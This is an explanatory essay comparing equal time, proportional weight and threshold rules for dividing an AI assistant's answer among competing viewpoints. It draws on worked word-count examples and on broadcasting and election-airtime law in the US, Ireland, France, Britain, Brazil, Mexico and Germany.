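# Equal time, proportional weight or thresholds: how AI answers should divide space among viewpoints

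## What is being shared out, and what do the three rules say?

People often ask AI assistants about contested questions, such as whether a state should execute murderers or a city should freeze rents. An assistant that does not pick a side has to fit several views into an answer of limited length. An allocation rule determines which views are included and how much of the answer each one gets. Broadcasters, election authorities and debate organisers have needed such rules for far longer than software companies, and most of the rules they have tried are versions or mixtures of equal time, proportional weight and thresholds.

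A Stanford Graduate School of Business article on work by the Stanford researcher Andrew Hall and coauthors describes a Google model's reply to a question about the death penalty. The reply gave strong arguments from both sides and concluded that there was "no widespread consensus on this issue" and that the states remained divided. A reply like that involves four decisions: which views to include, how many words to give each, which to put first, and whether to describe how opinion divides, which many answers don't do. This reply covered two views, but it could also have included people who would keep the penalty only for terrorism.

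Equal space doesn't have to suggest equal support if a sentence beside it gives the actual split, but someone has to choose what to count. The Google reply counted states. A count of people looks different, since Gallup has found majority support for the death penalty for decades, as Schaul (2026) pointed out in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*

### The rules, applied to 300 words

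Equal time gives every admitted view the same amount of space. Proportional weight gives each view space in proportion to its support. A threshold is the minimum support a view needs to appear at all. It only determines which views are admitted, so another rule must divide the space among them. A floor is the minimum space guaranteed to every admitted view. The basis is the measure of support, which may be votes, seats, opinion polls, expert opinion, evidence, or prominence in reliable sources.

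Suppose an assistant has 300 words for a question on which people hold four views, with 52, 30, 13 and 5% support.

| Rule | 52% view | 30% view | 13% view | 5% view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal time | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| Proportional weight | 156 | 90 | 39 | 15 |
| 10% threshold, then equal time | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 10% threshold, then proportional weight | 164 | 95 | 41 | 0 |
| 10% of the space shared equally, 90% by support | 148 | 88.5 | 42.6 | 21 |

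Depending on the rule, the largest view gets between a quarter and more than half of the answer, even though people's opinions are the same in each case. The choice of which views to include also matters much more under equal time. Excluding the smallest view frees 75 words for the other three under that rule, but only 15 under proportional weight.

The last row is a mixture modelled on Brazil's rule for free election broadcasts. Each view gets 7.5 words before support is counted, which is a very low floor. A floor of 40 words would raise the two small views to 40 each and leave 220 for the two larger ones, split about 140 and 80.

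The more scattered opinion is, the more of it a threshold can exclude. ACE Project, an online reference work on elections, says Germany adopted its 5% rule to limit the election of extremist groups. It also reports that in Turkey's 2002 election, 46% of all votes went to parties that fell short of the 10% threshold. Similarly, if a question had a dozen answers with about 8% support each, an AI applying a 10% threshold would include none of them.

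Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) give a formal version of the case against equal time in *Generative Social Choice*, which is about how to write a short list of statements that represents a whole group. In one example, nine people hold an opinion, one person holds the opposite, and each opinion gets one statement that takes up a tenth of the available length. Everyone agrees with one of the statements, but Boehmer and colleagues still call the pair potentially "highly misleading" because both opinions occupy equal space. Their fairness condition would give the majority nine tenths of the space.

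The strength of this objection depends on what readers take length to mean. If they read it as a sign of support, equal space misinforms them, though much of the problem goes away if the answer states the nine-to-one split. (The related term "false balance" refers to making views look comparably supported when the evidence strongly favours one; the example here is only about head counts.) In favour of equal space, an unfamiliar minority argument may take as many words to explain as the majority's, or more.

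### The threshold hidden in a short answer

Fifteen words are enough to state a position but probably not to give a reason for it. Suppose a view needs about 40 words before a reader who has never met it can understand it. In a 300-word answer, proportional weight gives 40 words only to views with at least 13.3% support (40/300), which creates a threshold that nobody chose. The 13% view in the example gets 39 words, one too few.

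Boehmer and colleagues build this division into their model. Each person in the group controls an equal share of the word budget, and a subgroup has enough words for a statement if its share of the group is at least the statement's length divided by the budget. In their tests on drug reviews, 80 reviewers shared 160 words, or two words each. The resulting lists had full sentences for the larger clusters of opinion and, at the end, entries such as "Disappointing." and "Disappointed hope." The second entry uses exactly one reviewer's allowance, so it formally represents that reviewer, but a reader learns almost nothing from it.

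The method still beat four alternatives on predicted reviewer satisfaction, including one that printed five statements of any length and ran to two or three times the budget. GPT-4o made these predictions, and no reviewers gave ratings of their own.

Election researchers have long known about the same effect. ACE Project distinguishes formal thresholds, which are set by law, from "effective, hidden, or natural" ones, which result from having few seats to fill. In a district with four seats, a candidate with less than about 10% of the vote is unlikely to win, whatever the legal threshold. The *Comparative Report on thresholds and other features of electoral systems* uses a rule of thumb of 75% divided by one more than the number of seats, which gives 15% for four seats. Because such estimates are loose, *Estimating Effective Electoral Thresholds* (2026) defines the effective threshold as the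 vote share at which a party has an even chance of winning its first seat. Estimates for AI answers should be loose too, because no one knows exactly how many words a view needs.

The length of an assistant's answer corresponds to the number of seats, and it varies enormously. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* found that the median AI summary in Google search results collected in April 2025 was 67 words long. At 40 words per view, the hidden threshold is 60%, so only a view with a solid majority gets its 40 words. For the longest summary, at 369 words, the threshold is 11%. In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026), models that had to give several perspectives on a situation, with no length limit, produced answers averaging between 162 and 897 tokens. Tokens are the word fragments that models work in, and at roughly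 three quarters of a word each, that is about 120 to 670 words. The hidden threshold then ranges from about 33% down to 6%. Under the same rule and on the same question, the 13% view would be included with one model and in effect dropped with another.

All this depends on the figure of 40 words, which is an assumption. Schaul had models answer political questions in at most 30 words, and Google's Gemini fitted both a left-leaning and a right-leaning position into more than 90% of its answers. So a bare position needs perhaps 15 words. If that were enough, the hidden threshold in a 300-word answer would fall to 5%, and all four views in the example would pass. Anthropic's spokesperson objected that Claude generally has more room for context than Schaul's test allowed. The objection is fair, and short answers drop context first.

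The mixed formula lowers the hidden threshold only slightly, from 13.3% to about 12% in the four-view example when 10% of the space is shared equally. Giving the 5% view 40 words would require sharing about 42% of the space equally, or writing an 800-word answer under plain proportional weight. Under equal time, a 300-word answer has room for only seven views at 40 words each, so if there are eight, someone has to decide which one to leave out.

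### Support among whom?

Proportional weight and thresholds both need a basis, and the choice of basis can matter more than the choice of rule. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* asked American adults and a group of AI experts what impact AI will have on the United States over the next 20 years. The table shows how proportional weight would divide a 300-word reply based on their answers, excluding those who were unsure (16% of the public, 6% of the experts).

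| Expected impact | Public | Experts | Words, public basis | Words, expert basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 17% | 56% | 60 | 179 |
| Negative | 35% | 15% | 124 | 48 |
| Equally positive and negative | 33% | 23% | 116 | 73 |

Under proportional weight, optimism gets half as much room as pessimism if the public is the basis, and nearly four times as much if the experts are. A 20% threshold, applied to the percentages as Pew published them, would remove the optimists entirely if the public is the basis, and the pessimists if the experts are. The result also depends on which experts are surveyed. Among the experts in the survey, 63% of the men but only 36% of the women expected a positive impact.

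A rent freeze in New York gives an even clearer reversal. City & State's *Poll: 3 in 4 New Yorkers want a rent freeze* (2025) reported a survey of 854 likely voters by Data for Progress, a left-leaning think tank, in which 78% supported freezing rents in the city's rent-stabilized apartments. Kent Clark Center's *Housing in New York* asked a panel of prominent economists whether a four-year freeze would substantially improve the availability of affordable housing for low- and middle-income households. Of the 41 who answered, 3 agreed, 6 were uncertain and 32 (also 78%) disagreed. In a 300-word answer, a 78% share is 234 words, which go to supporters of the freeze if voters are the basis and to sceptics if economists are. Weighting each economist by reported confidence raises the sceptics' share to about 87%.

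But the two groups answered different questions. The voters said whether they wanted a freeze, and the economists predicted one of its effects. A voter can accept the prediction and still want to protect current tenants, whom several of the economists expected a freeze to help. Replacing the polls with the panel therefore changes the question from what the city should do to what would happen. An answer that hides this change is misleading even if its arithmetic is correct.

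Some of these gaps appear even when both figures measure support for the same policy. The Wall Street Journal found that 79% of voters and 10% of economists favoured ending taxes on tips, according to Axios' *Harris and Trump economic policies divide voters and economists* (2024). In a 300-word answer, supporters would get 237 words if space followed voters' views and 30 if it followed economists'.

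### What counts as one view?

Equal time is appealing in large part because it needs no basis. But it does need a list of views, and the way views are listed can change each side's share just as a basis can, though less noticeably. For example, some opponents of the death penalty fear executing innocent people, and others think the state should never kill. If they are counted as one view because they share a conclusion, they get 150 words of a 300-word answer and supporters get the other 150. If they are counted as two views because their reasons differ, each of the three views gets 100 words, so opponents get twice as much space as supporters.

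The effect of splitting a view depends on the rule. If the 52% view in the earlier example splits into two halves, its total rises from 75 words to 120 under equal time but stays at 156 under proportional weight. If the 13% view splits into groups of 7% and 6%, both fall below a 10% threshold and are left out. Under proportional weight they are included, with 21 and 18 words, but fall below the hidden threshold.

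Voting theorists call near-identical options clones. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) gives the example of a group choosing between a Chinese restaurant, which 52% prefer, and an Indian one. Someone then lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors as separate options, and each floor gets 26% of first choices. If only first choices count, the Indian restaurant now wins with 48%, although nobody's taste has changed. Under a rule with "independence of clones", the same restaurant would win before and after the split, but equal time lacks this property.

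The problem also arises in model training. Developers commonly train a reward model, which scores possible answers, on people's choices between pairs of answers. Those pairs can include many paraphrases of one substantive answer. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains that adding such near-duplicates can change both the scores and the total probability that the trained model gives to that answer.

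People who divide things up by hand are also swayed by how the groups are drawn. In *How common depictions of wealth distributions can bias people to underestimate inequality*, Bogard, West and Fox (2026) asked 165 Americans how wealth should ideally be spread across five groups. Participants gave the richest fifth of the population 27% of the wealth when the groups were equal fifths, and 48% when three of the five groups were slices of that richest fifth. Bogard and colleagues think people start from an even split across whatever groups they see and then adjust too little for size. The experiment was about money, so it is only suggestive here, but an editor who starts from an even split across the listed views could make the same mistake.

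Some questions have no natural unit to count. For *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 medical dilemmas, each with two defensible recommendations and up to four values at stake: autonomy, benefit to the patient, avoiding harm, and justice. An assistant could give each recommendation half the answer. It could also give each of the four values a quarter, so a recommendation favoured by three values would get three quarters. Or it could divide the space in proportion to physicians' views, so a 55–45 split would mean 165 words against 135 in a 300-word answer.

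Whoever lists the views therefore has a lot of power over the answer, even when it looks even-handed. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point about the lists researchers use to test models. The result depends on who proposed the views, who judged them relevant or defensible, and what happened when those judges disagreed. A longer list doesn't solve the problem, because a model can look more pluralistic just by producing more views, including some that nobody supports.

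## What happens when every side must get equal time?

Elections should be the easiest place to apply equal time, because the list of candidates is already set. The United States has tried it since 1927, currently under section 315 of the Communications Act of 1934. Most people call this the equal time rule, though lawyers call it the equal opportunities rule. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses broadcast stations, enforces it.

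### Who can claim, and what a station owes

A claim to equal time starts when a legally qualified candidate, whatever their standing in the polls, appears on a station by voice or picture outside certain kinds of news programme. The FCC (2026) explained in guidance to television stations that legally qualified candidates must have publicly announced that they are running and must meet the legal requirements for holding the office.

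If the candidate got the time free, the station must record the appearance in its online political file as soon as possible. Opponents for the same office then have a week to ask for a turn, and the station doesn't have to seek them out. An opponent who asks gets the same amount of time on the same terms, in a slot that normally draws a comparable audience, so ten minutes before dawn wouldn't make up for ten minutes of prime time. The station may not censor what the candidate says.

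Equal time can work smoothly when there are two well-known candidates. After Kamala Harris appeared on NBC's *Saturday Night Live* days before the 2024 election, Brendan Carr, then an FCC commissioner, accused the network of breaking the law. But as Terry and Ugland (2026) point out in *Unequal Enforcement Of The Equal Time Rule*, there was no violation because NBC offered Donald Trump equal time.

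Until 1959 the statute made no exception for news. That year Lar Daly, a perennial candidate, ran for mayor of Chicago. Local stations had shown film of the incumbent, Richard J. Daley, carrying out official duties such as welcoming the president of Argentina. Daly demanded equal time, and the FCC agreed with him. On that reading, a station that showed an incumbent at work in a news bulletin would have to give every rival equal time.

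Congress amended the law within months to exempt newscasts, news interviews, on-the-spot coverage of news events, and documentaries in which the candidate's appearance is incidental, if each is "bona fide". According to MTSU's *Equal Time Rule*, Congress wanted to relieve broadcasters of the impossible task of giving free time to every minor candidate.

The exemptions brought back the need to judge editors' motives, which equal time is supposed to make unnecessary. To decide whether a programme is a genuine news interview, the FCC considers whether it is regularly scheduled and whether a broadcaster or independent producer controls it, which are both easy to check. But the FCC also considers whether the producers choose guests and content for newsworthiness or to help or harm a candidate, which it has to infer.

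### The cheapest way to be equal

Section 315 requires stations to give candidates equal time but doesn't set how much, so a station that interviews none of them owes nothing. If six people are running and the station interviews one of them for ten minutes, it may owe the other five a total of 50 minutes.

The equal-time rule nearly prevented the first televised presidential debates. In 1960 the FCC didn't regard debates as exempt news, so minor candidates could have claimed as much airtime as John F. Kennedy or Richard Nixon received. Kennedy and Nixon held four debates of about an hour, which gave each man roughly two hours. If ten other candidates had each claimed the same, broadcasters would have had to give them 20 more hours. Congress suspended the rule for that year's presidential race, and the debates went ahead.

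It did not suspend the rule for the next three elections, and none of them had a presidential debate. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Lyndon Johnson in 1964 and Nixon in 1968 and 1972 had their own reasons for not giving an opponent a platform. In 1975 the FCC decided that a debate could count as on-the-spot news coverage if someone independent of the candidates sponsored it, and the debates returned the following year. (Who gets onto the stage is a separate question, with rules of its own.)

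Macmillan's *Political Broadcasts and Equal Opportunity*, a textbook chapter, claims more broadly that the rule leads many stations to avoid all political programming. Some of them would probably avoid it anyway, since politics annoys part of any audience. Stations can't shut out candidates for federal office, because Congress has required them since the early 1970s to give those candidates reasonable access to airtime, which usually means selling them advertisements. Candidates for mayor have no such right.

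### The FCC's 2026 notice and *The View*

Talk shows had mostly lost the incentive to stay silent by the 2000s because the FCC kept widening the news-interview exemption. RCFP's *All things not so equal* traces this expansion from the *Donahue* show in 1984 through *Jerry Springer* to Howard Stern's radio programme. In 2006 FCC staff exempted the interviews on Jay Leno's *Tonight Show*, although the commission had refused an exemption to an earlier host, Jack Paar, in 1960.

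On January 21, 2026, with Carr now chairman, the FCC's Media Bureau told television stations not to rely on those rulings. It said each ruling covered only the programme that had requested it, as that programme existed at the time. The bureau had seen no evidence that interviews on any current late-night or daytime talk show would qualify, and it invited stations that wanted certainty to petition for a ruling. The FCC presented this as guidance on existing law. Terry and Ugland call it a change of interpretation, and in practice that seems right. The statute stayed the same, but producers who used to assume that an interview was exempt now had to assume that it wasn't. Suhr writes in *The FCC's Public Notice on "Bona Fide News"* that shows featuring candidates will have to give those candidates' opponents access on request.

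The effects came quickly. In February CBS blocked Stephen Colbert's interview with James Talarico, a Democrat running for the Senate in Texas, and the interview then drew 7.5 million views on YouTube (The Washington Times, 2026). That week Carr confirmed to reporters that the FCC had "an enforcement action underway" over ABC's daytime show *The View* (Fortune, 2026).

Tani (2026), in *'The View' throttles back political candidate bookings following FCC inquiry*, found that the show hosted no candidates in competitive midterm races between then and early July. Staff turned down two congressional candidates proposed by New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, citing the FCC inquiry as one reason. A network source told Tani that booking several unelected local figures would have been highly unusual anyway, so the inquiry may not explain that refusal. It is harder to find another explanation for the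 complete absence of candidates in competitive races, because the programme had been a regular campaign stop since 1997.

The FCC's concern about imbalance has some basis. During the 2025 race for mayor, *The View* hosted the Democrat Mamdani and the former Democratic governor Andrew Cuomo, but the Republican, Curtis Sliwa, did not appear. Without the exemption, Sliwa could have claimed equal time. But in 2026, candidates in close races stopped appearing on the show, and it did not book a Republican to match each Democrat.

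ABC and its Houston station petitioned the FCC in May to declare *The View* exempt from the equal-time rule. The network relies on a 2002 FCC decision in the show's favour, according to *ABC fights back against FCC regulators in dispute over 'The View'* (Noveck, 2026). When the FCC invited public comment on the petition, it described that decision as a letter from a staffer. More than 77,000 comments had arrived by July, and ABC says most were supportive. But ABC had urged its viewers to write in, so the total is a poor guide to public opinion.

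Meanwhile the dispute had spread to ABC's licences. In April the FCC opened an early review of all eight stations ABC owns (de Guzman, 2026, *Not a Close Case*), and ABC and its parent company, Disney, sued in August. The FCC gave Disney's diversity practices as its reason for the review. On November 25 Judge Loren AliKhan halted the review, finding that it was probably unconstitutional retaliation for ABC's speech. She declined to forbid the FCC from threatening ABC over its content, and the FCC plans to appeal the rest of the ruling (Terence, 2026, *Disney scores a court victory over the FCC in 1st Amendment lawsuit*). The ruling concerns retaliation, so it doesn't settle whether *The View* is a news interview programme. It also came after the midterms. By then Talarico had won the Senate seat, and ABC had put Jimmy Kimmel's interview with him on YouTube and kept it off television (NPR,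 2026, *U.S. Judge rules FCC violated ABC's free speech rights to please Trump*).

It is hard to tell how much of the silence in 2026 came from equal time itself and how much from fear of this particular regulator. A station that trusted the FCC might have booked one candidate and waited to see which rivals asked for time. But the news exemption gave the FCC so much discretion, and equal time would be close to unworkable without that exemption.

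### Contrasting views without equal minutes

People often confuse section 315 with the fairness doctrine, which the FCC announced in 1949 and abandoned in 1987. The doctrine applied to issues, not candidates' appearances. It required stations to cover controversial matters of public importance and to give a reasonable opportunity for contrasting views on them, but it didn't require equal time. A station could choose who spoke for the other side and put that person on a different programme in a different week. On paper, the duty to cover controversy also barred stations from staying silent, which section 315 doesn't do.

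The Supreme Court upheld the doctrine in *Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. FCC* (1969). A Pennsylvania station had carried an attack by the preacher Billy James Hargis on Fred Cook, who had written a book critical of the politician Barry Goldwater. When the station refused to give Cook free time to reply, the FCC ordered it to do so. The station argued that the order violated its freedom of speech. The Court reasoned that far more people want to broadcast than there are frequencies, and that two stations on one frequency drown each other out, so the government has to license some and refuse the rest. A licence holder therefore has no constitutional right to monopolise a frequency, and the government may require it to share. The Court gave priority to "the right of the viewers and listeners, not the right of the broadcasters".

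The broadcasters warned that such duties would lead stations to avoid controversial issues. The Court called this speculative and said that the FCC could insist on proper coverage if it happened. By 1987 the FCC itself had concluded that the doctrine was discouraging coverage, and that cable and new stations had weakened the scarcity argument for keeping it.

That second point has become much stronger since. In its petition over *The View*, ABC says people can now find virtually any brand of political commentary through podcasts, cable, streaming and social media, where the equal opportunities rule doesn't apply (Michigan Public, *ABC argues Trump administration is trying to chill free speech*, 2026). Scarcity is an even weaker reason to impose equal time on AI assistants by law, since they use no broadcast frequencies. Space in a single answer is limited, and some users read nothing else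 on the question. That gives developers a reason to allocate the space carefully, but it doesn't obviously justify the state doing so.

### Equal among parties, unequal between sides

On November 24, 1995, Ireland voted on whether to remove its constitutional ban on divorce. The public broadcaster, RTÉ, aired party political broadcasts, in which each party makes its case unchallenged, and gave some of this time to campaign groups outside the parties. All the main parties favoured a Yes vote, so the No side depended on the campaign groups.

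| | Uncontested airtime | Share of airtime | Share of vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 42.5 minutes | 81% | 50.3% |
| No | 10 minutes | 19% | 49.7% |

Yes won by 9,114 votes. Splitting the same total time equally would have given No another 16 minutes, and with a margin that small, nobody can tell whether that would have changed the result.

Anthony Coughlan, a lecturer at Trinity College Dublin, took the figures to the Broadcasting Complaints Commission, which rejected the complaint. Coughlan then went to the High Court and won in 1998. RTÉ and the commission appealed, and in January 2000 the Supreme Court ruled for Coughlan by a majority.

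RTÉ had a statutory duty to be fair and impartial, but under the same statute this duty didn't prevent it from carrying party political broadcasts. RTÉ had treated that as permission to divide time among parties, much as it would in a general election. The majority disagreed because voters in a general election choose among parties, whereas in a referendum the people themselves decide whether to change the constitution, by voting Yes or No. Parties have no privileged place in that decision. A week before the 1995 vote, the court had ruled that the government could not spend public money campaigning for one side, and the majority now applied similar reasoning to a public broadcaster. RTÉ didn't have to carry party broadcasts in a referendum, but if it did, it had to treat Yes and No equally.

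One judge, Donal Barrington, dissented, and there is a serious argument against equal time. Elected parties represent most voters, and leading public opinion on constitutional questions is part of their job. When every party in parliament agrees, strict equality gives the few groups that disagree as much airtime as all the parties together. The result weakens that argument in this case. Almost half the voters rejected a proposal that all the main parties supported, so party membership was a very bad guide to how opinion on divorce divided. Dividing airtime in proportion to the eventual vote would have given each side almost exactly the same number of minutes as equal time.

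In effect, RTÉ's list of parties contained several clones of Yes.

Some Irish broadcasters took the judgment to mean that every referendum programme had to give both sides exactly equal time. The Broadcasting Authority of Ireland, the regulator at the time, later corrected this in its guidelines. News and discussion had to be fair to both sides, but stations didn't have to split the time equally or match each speaker with an opponent. Party political broadcasts, which Coughlan had complained about, still had to give Yes and No equal total time. The distinction makes sense because a presenter can challenge weak claims in a discussion but not in an uncontested broadcast, so the length of the broadcast matters more.

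### A twelfth each

France applies equal time more strictly than the United States, but only briefly. The official presidential campaign begins on the second Monday before the first round of voting. From then on, radio and television channels must give all candidates equal speaking time and equal total airtime, which includes reports about them and their supporters. Programming conditions must also be comparable, so a channel can't interview the favourites in the evening and give minor candidates their time overnight. Before the official campaign, channels follow a looser standard called *équité*, which takes account of each candidate's standing.

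Twelve candidates ran in France's 2022 presidential election, so each had a right to 8.3% of the time. Emmanuel Macron, who came first with 27.9% of the vote, got less than a third of his proportional share, while Nathalie Arthaud, who came last with 0.6%, got about fifteen times hers. An assistant that followed the French rule in a 300-word answer would have 25 words for each candidate, well under the 40 or so that an unfamiliar view may need.

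The field is small enough for television, at twelve candidates, only because France requires each one to collect signatures from 500 elected officials, most of them mayors. Strict equality therefore applies only to candidates who have passed a threshold. It used to begin as soon as the list of candidates became official, but broadcasters complained that this made them cut their coverage, and in 2016 parliament limited it to the official campaign.

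### How well does the case for equal time hold up?

Equal time is attractive mainly because nobody has to judge merit. An editor who thinks a candidate is a crank must still give them the same ten minutes as everyone else, and a regulator who shares the editor's opinion can't act on it. Breaches are also easy to detect. Coughlan needed only the running times to show that one side had received more than four times as much as the other, whereas a complaint about unfair tone could have gone on indefinitely.

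Equal time protects newcomers too. Macron founded a party in April 2016 and won the presidency in May 2017. If French channels had allocated time by votes at the previous election, his party would have received none. Strict equality may not have made the difference, because it applied only in the last weeks of the campaign, when Macron was already near the top of the polls. A proportional rule based on polls would have worked as well for him, but not for a newcomer whom pollsters hadn't yet listed.

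The best-supported objection to equal time is that it can lead to silence. The American experience from 1960 to 2026 and the French reform of 2016 both suggest that broadcasters who may choose between equal coverage and none will often choose none. An AI assistant could do the same, since refusing to discuss any candidate treats them all equally. A developer that adopts equal time therefore also needs a rule about when the assistant must answer, as the fairness doctrine had for stations. But an assistant has less reason than a broadcaster to avoid a subject, because adding a view takes a few sentences rather than an hour of prime time.

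A growing number of candidates is a smaller problem in principle, because a threshold can limit how many get time. But someone has to set the threshold, which weakens the claim that nobody judges merit. The American news exemptions also weaken that claim, since they let well-known candidates appear without their rivals whenever a regulator accepts that the programme is news.

Equal time also requires deciding what counts as a side. In *Coughlan*, the referendum allowed only Yes or No, so the court could hold RTÉ to those two answers. An assistant can also take the sides from the ballot when someone asks about a ballot measure. But no official document lists the possible answers when someone asks what a city should do about high rents.

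## How do broadcasters and encyclopedias weight views by their support?

Editors mostly give more room to views with more support when nobody has drawn up an official list of answers. British broadcasters use judgement to decide how much more, while Brazil, Mexico and Germany set the amounts, or limits on them, by law. Wikipedia's editors weight views by their standing in published sources, not by how many people hold them.

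### What "due" means in British broadcasting

The regulator Ofcom requires British broadcasters to show "due impartiality" on political controversies and public policy. Impartiality means not favouring one side over another. *Section five* of Ofcom's Broadcasting Code defines "due" as "adequate or appropriate to the subject and nature of the programme". Broadcasters therefore don't have to divide time equally or include every argument. What is adequate also depends on the type of channel, what its audience expects and how clearly the programme signals its approach.

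On major controversies, broadcasters must include "an appropriately wide range of significant views" and give them due weight, either in one programme or in clearly linked and timely ones. On lesser controversies, they can be impartial across a whole series, so a one-sided documentary may be acceptable if a later programme covers the other side. An assistant is less able to balance one answer with a later one, because the user may never ask a second question.

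RT, the Russian state-funded channel, tried to extend the principle by arguing that its viewers already knew what everyone else thought and came to it for the Russian perspective. According to the law firm Wiggin, Ofcom had declined to count the dominant narrative in other media because due impartiality would then be achieved only by implication. The Court of Appeal ruled against RT in 2021.

A similar idea resurfaced in October 2026, when an MP asked Ofcom's new chair, Ian Cheshire, whether the regulator was too lenient with the right-leaning channel GB News. Cheshire encouraged two of its critics to set up a left-wing version. *Ofcom is not doing its job on impartiality* (Barnett, 2026) argues that Ofcom misunderstands the law. The wording of the Communications Act supports Barnett, because it places the impartiality duty on the provider of each service, so a second channel leaning the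 other way wouldn't discharge the first one's duty.

The BBC must follow Ofcom's code and also has its own guidelines, last revised in 2025. The guidelines base impartiality on "good judgement" rather than a "mathematical formula", according to Broadcast's *Corporation places much-debated topic ahead of accuracy in refreshed guidelines*. The BBC has long used "due weight" to mean that a minority view need not get as much room as the consensus, and a 2011 review of its science coverage stressed this point. The 2025 guidelines add that impartiality "does not prevent objective judgements being made". They also extend the duty of impartiality beyond politics to any subject of serious public debate, and suggest that programme-makers may need to explain how they achieved it.

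### A party with 7% in one poll and no past votes

During elections, Ofcom's *Section six* (2024) requires broadcasters to weigh parties by evidence of "past electoral support and/or current support", and to consider coverage for others with significant views. Ofcom gives votes more weight than polls because, as its *Evidence of past electoral support and evidence of current support* (2025) explains, an election records what voters chose, while support in a poll may never turn into votes. Ofcom considers at least the last two elections of the same kind and gives the older one less weight.

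A by-election in June 2026 in Makerfield, a constituency in north-west England, tested this. The BBC invited five of the fourteen candidates onto a special edition of its debate programme *Question Time*. It left out Restore Britain, a party registered that March, although the only local poll published by then had put the party third.

| Party | Vote in 2024 | Local poll, May 2026 | On the panel? |
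|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | 45.2% | 43% | Yes |
| Reform UK | 31.8% | 40% | Yes |
| Conservative | 10.9% | 2% | Yes |
| Liberal Democrat | 6.8% | 4% | Yes |
| Green | 4.4% | 3% | Yes |
| Restore Britain | did not exist | 7% | No |

Ofcom's *Decision of the Election Committee on a complaint* (2026) rejected Restore Britain's complaint. The BBC had pointed out that only 358 of the 504 people polled were likely voters who named a party, so the party's 7% represented 25 people. National polls put Restore Britain at 3 or 4%, apart from some that the party had commissioned. The party had also chosen not to contest that May's local elections in the area. The BBC showed every candidate's name and party on screen twice, and covered Restore Britain in other programmes.

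The small sample is a weaker argument than it looks. By a simple calculation, chance could explain the party's three-point lead over the Liberal Democrats, but hardly its five-point lead over the Conservatives. The decision rests on preferring votes to polls, and a three-month-old party has no past votes. Ofcom's committee seems to have recognised this problem, because it told broadcasters to keep new evidence of support under review during a campaign. Ofcom's *Note to Broadcasters* (2026) repeated the instruction in July.

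New parties have an easier route to party election broadcasts, the short films in which parties make their own case. Under Ofcom's rules, broadcasters offer each qualifying party at least one, and offer more to parties with more support. In a general election, a party qualifies by contesting a sixth of the seats, so a new party can get its first broadcast by fielding enough candidates, even if it is polling poorly.

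### Brazil turns seats into seconds

Brazilian television and radio stations must carry free election broadcasts in fixed blocks. As TRE-SP, the electoral court for São Paulo, sets out the formula, candidates share 10% of the time equally and 90% in proportion to their parties' seats in the Chamber of Deputies. If several parties back one candidate, the seats of the six largest count. In symbols, a candidate's time is

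T × (e/n + (1 − e) × s),

where T is the length of the block, e the part shared equally (0.1 in Brazil), n the number of candidates and s the candidate's share of the seats that count.

For the 2026 presidential election, the block lasted 750 seconds (12 minutes 30 seconds), and four candidates qualified. The equal part was 75 seconds, or 18.75 seconds each. The national electoral court published the resulting times (TSE, 2026). Flávio Bolsonaro's Liberal Party (PL) had 98 seats (Altoé, 2026). For the other three candidates, the table uses the only set of seat totals that fits the court's figures, assuming the court dropped fractions of a second.

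| Party or coalition | Seats | Equal part | Part by seats | Official time | Time if a third were equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lula's coalition | 127 | 18.75 s | 312.9 s | 5 min 31 s | 4 min 54 s |
| PL | 98 | 18.75 s | 241.4 s | 4 min 20 s | 4 min 1 s |
| PSD | 42 | 18.75 s | 103.5 s | 2 min 2 s | 2 min 19 s |
| Avante | 7 | 18.75 s | 17.2 s | 35 s | 1 min 15 s |

Each seat added about two and a half seconds per block. The last column shows how much time the candidates would have had if Brazil had kept the one-third equal share in its original 1997 law. Avante's time would have more than doubled, while Lula would have lost only 37 seconds.

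The four totals add up to 274 of the Chamber's 513 seats. The other seats belonged to parties that backed none of the four candidates and gave nobody any time, so a candidate could gain time by winning over one of those parties. Before the deadline, Flávio Bolsonaro was courting the Republicanos party, whose seats would have put him slightly ahead of Lula, according to O Popular's *Flávio terá 20% menos tempo na TV do que Lula*. A candidate's time therefore depends partly on how well party leaders bargain, and it can change by a minute or more without any voter changing their mind.

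Brazil gives airtime only to candidates supported by a party that reached a minimum result at the last election for the Chamber. In 2026 this excluded Romeu Zema and Renan Santos, among others. The part of the airtime that is divided equally shrinks as more candidates run. With the 13 candidates of 2018, it came to less than six seconds each. Congresso em Foco's *Decisão do TSE beneficia propaganda eleitoral de Marina e Bolsonaro* reported that the electoral court let candidates with under 30 seconds a block save up their time and use it on fewer dates. This was a sensible remedy, because such short slots act as a hidden threshold, and one slot of 40 seconds is more useful than five of eight.

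### Larger floors in Mexico and Germany

Mexico uses the same kind of formula but divides a larger part equally. Under its 2007 constitutional reform, parties share 30% of their airtime equally and 70% according to their votes at the last election for the lower house. A newly registered party has no such votes, so it gets a share of only the 30%.

Germany's Parties Act applies what lawyers call graded equality. Section 5 covers any public body that provides facilities or services to parties, and broadcasters follow the same principle when they allocate free election spots. Equal treatment is the default, but the provider may reduce a party's share according to its importance, which depends especially on earlier election results. Each party must still get the minimum it needs to achieve its purpose. A party with a parliamentary group in the Bundestag must get at least half as much as any other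 party.

In Germany's 2025 federal election, the Christian Democrats (CDU) won 22.6% of the vote and the Left won 8.8%. If a broadcaster gave the CDU eight spots, strict proportion would give the Left three, but section 5 would require four, half the CDU's number. Sahra Wagenknecht's party, BSW, won 4.98% and missed the 5% threshold for seats by fewer than 10,000 votes, so it has no parliamentary group and is not guaranteed half the CDU's spots.

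The table below shows how the three systems would divide the 300-word answer from earlier among four views with 52, 30, 13 and 5% support. The German column assumes that every view has the equivalent of a parliamentary group and that support decides the rest.

| View | Brazil (10% equal) | Mexico (30% equal) | Germany (at least half the largest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 148 | 132 | 116 |
| 30% | 89 | 86 | 67 |
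| 13% | 43 | 50 | 58 |
| 5% | 21 | 33 | 58 |

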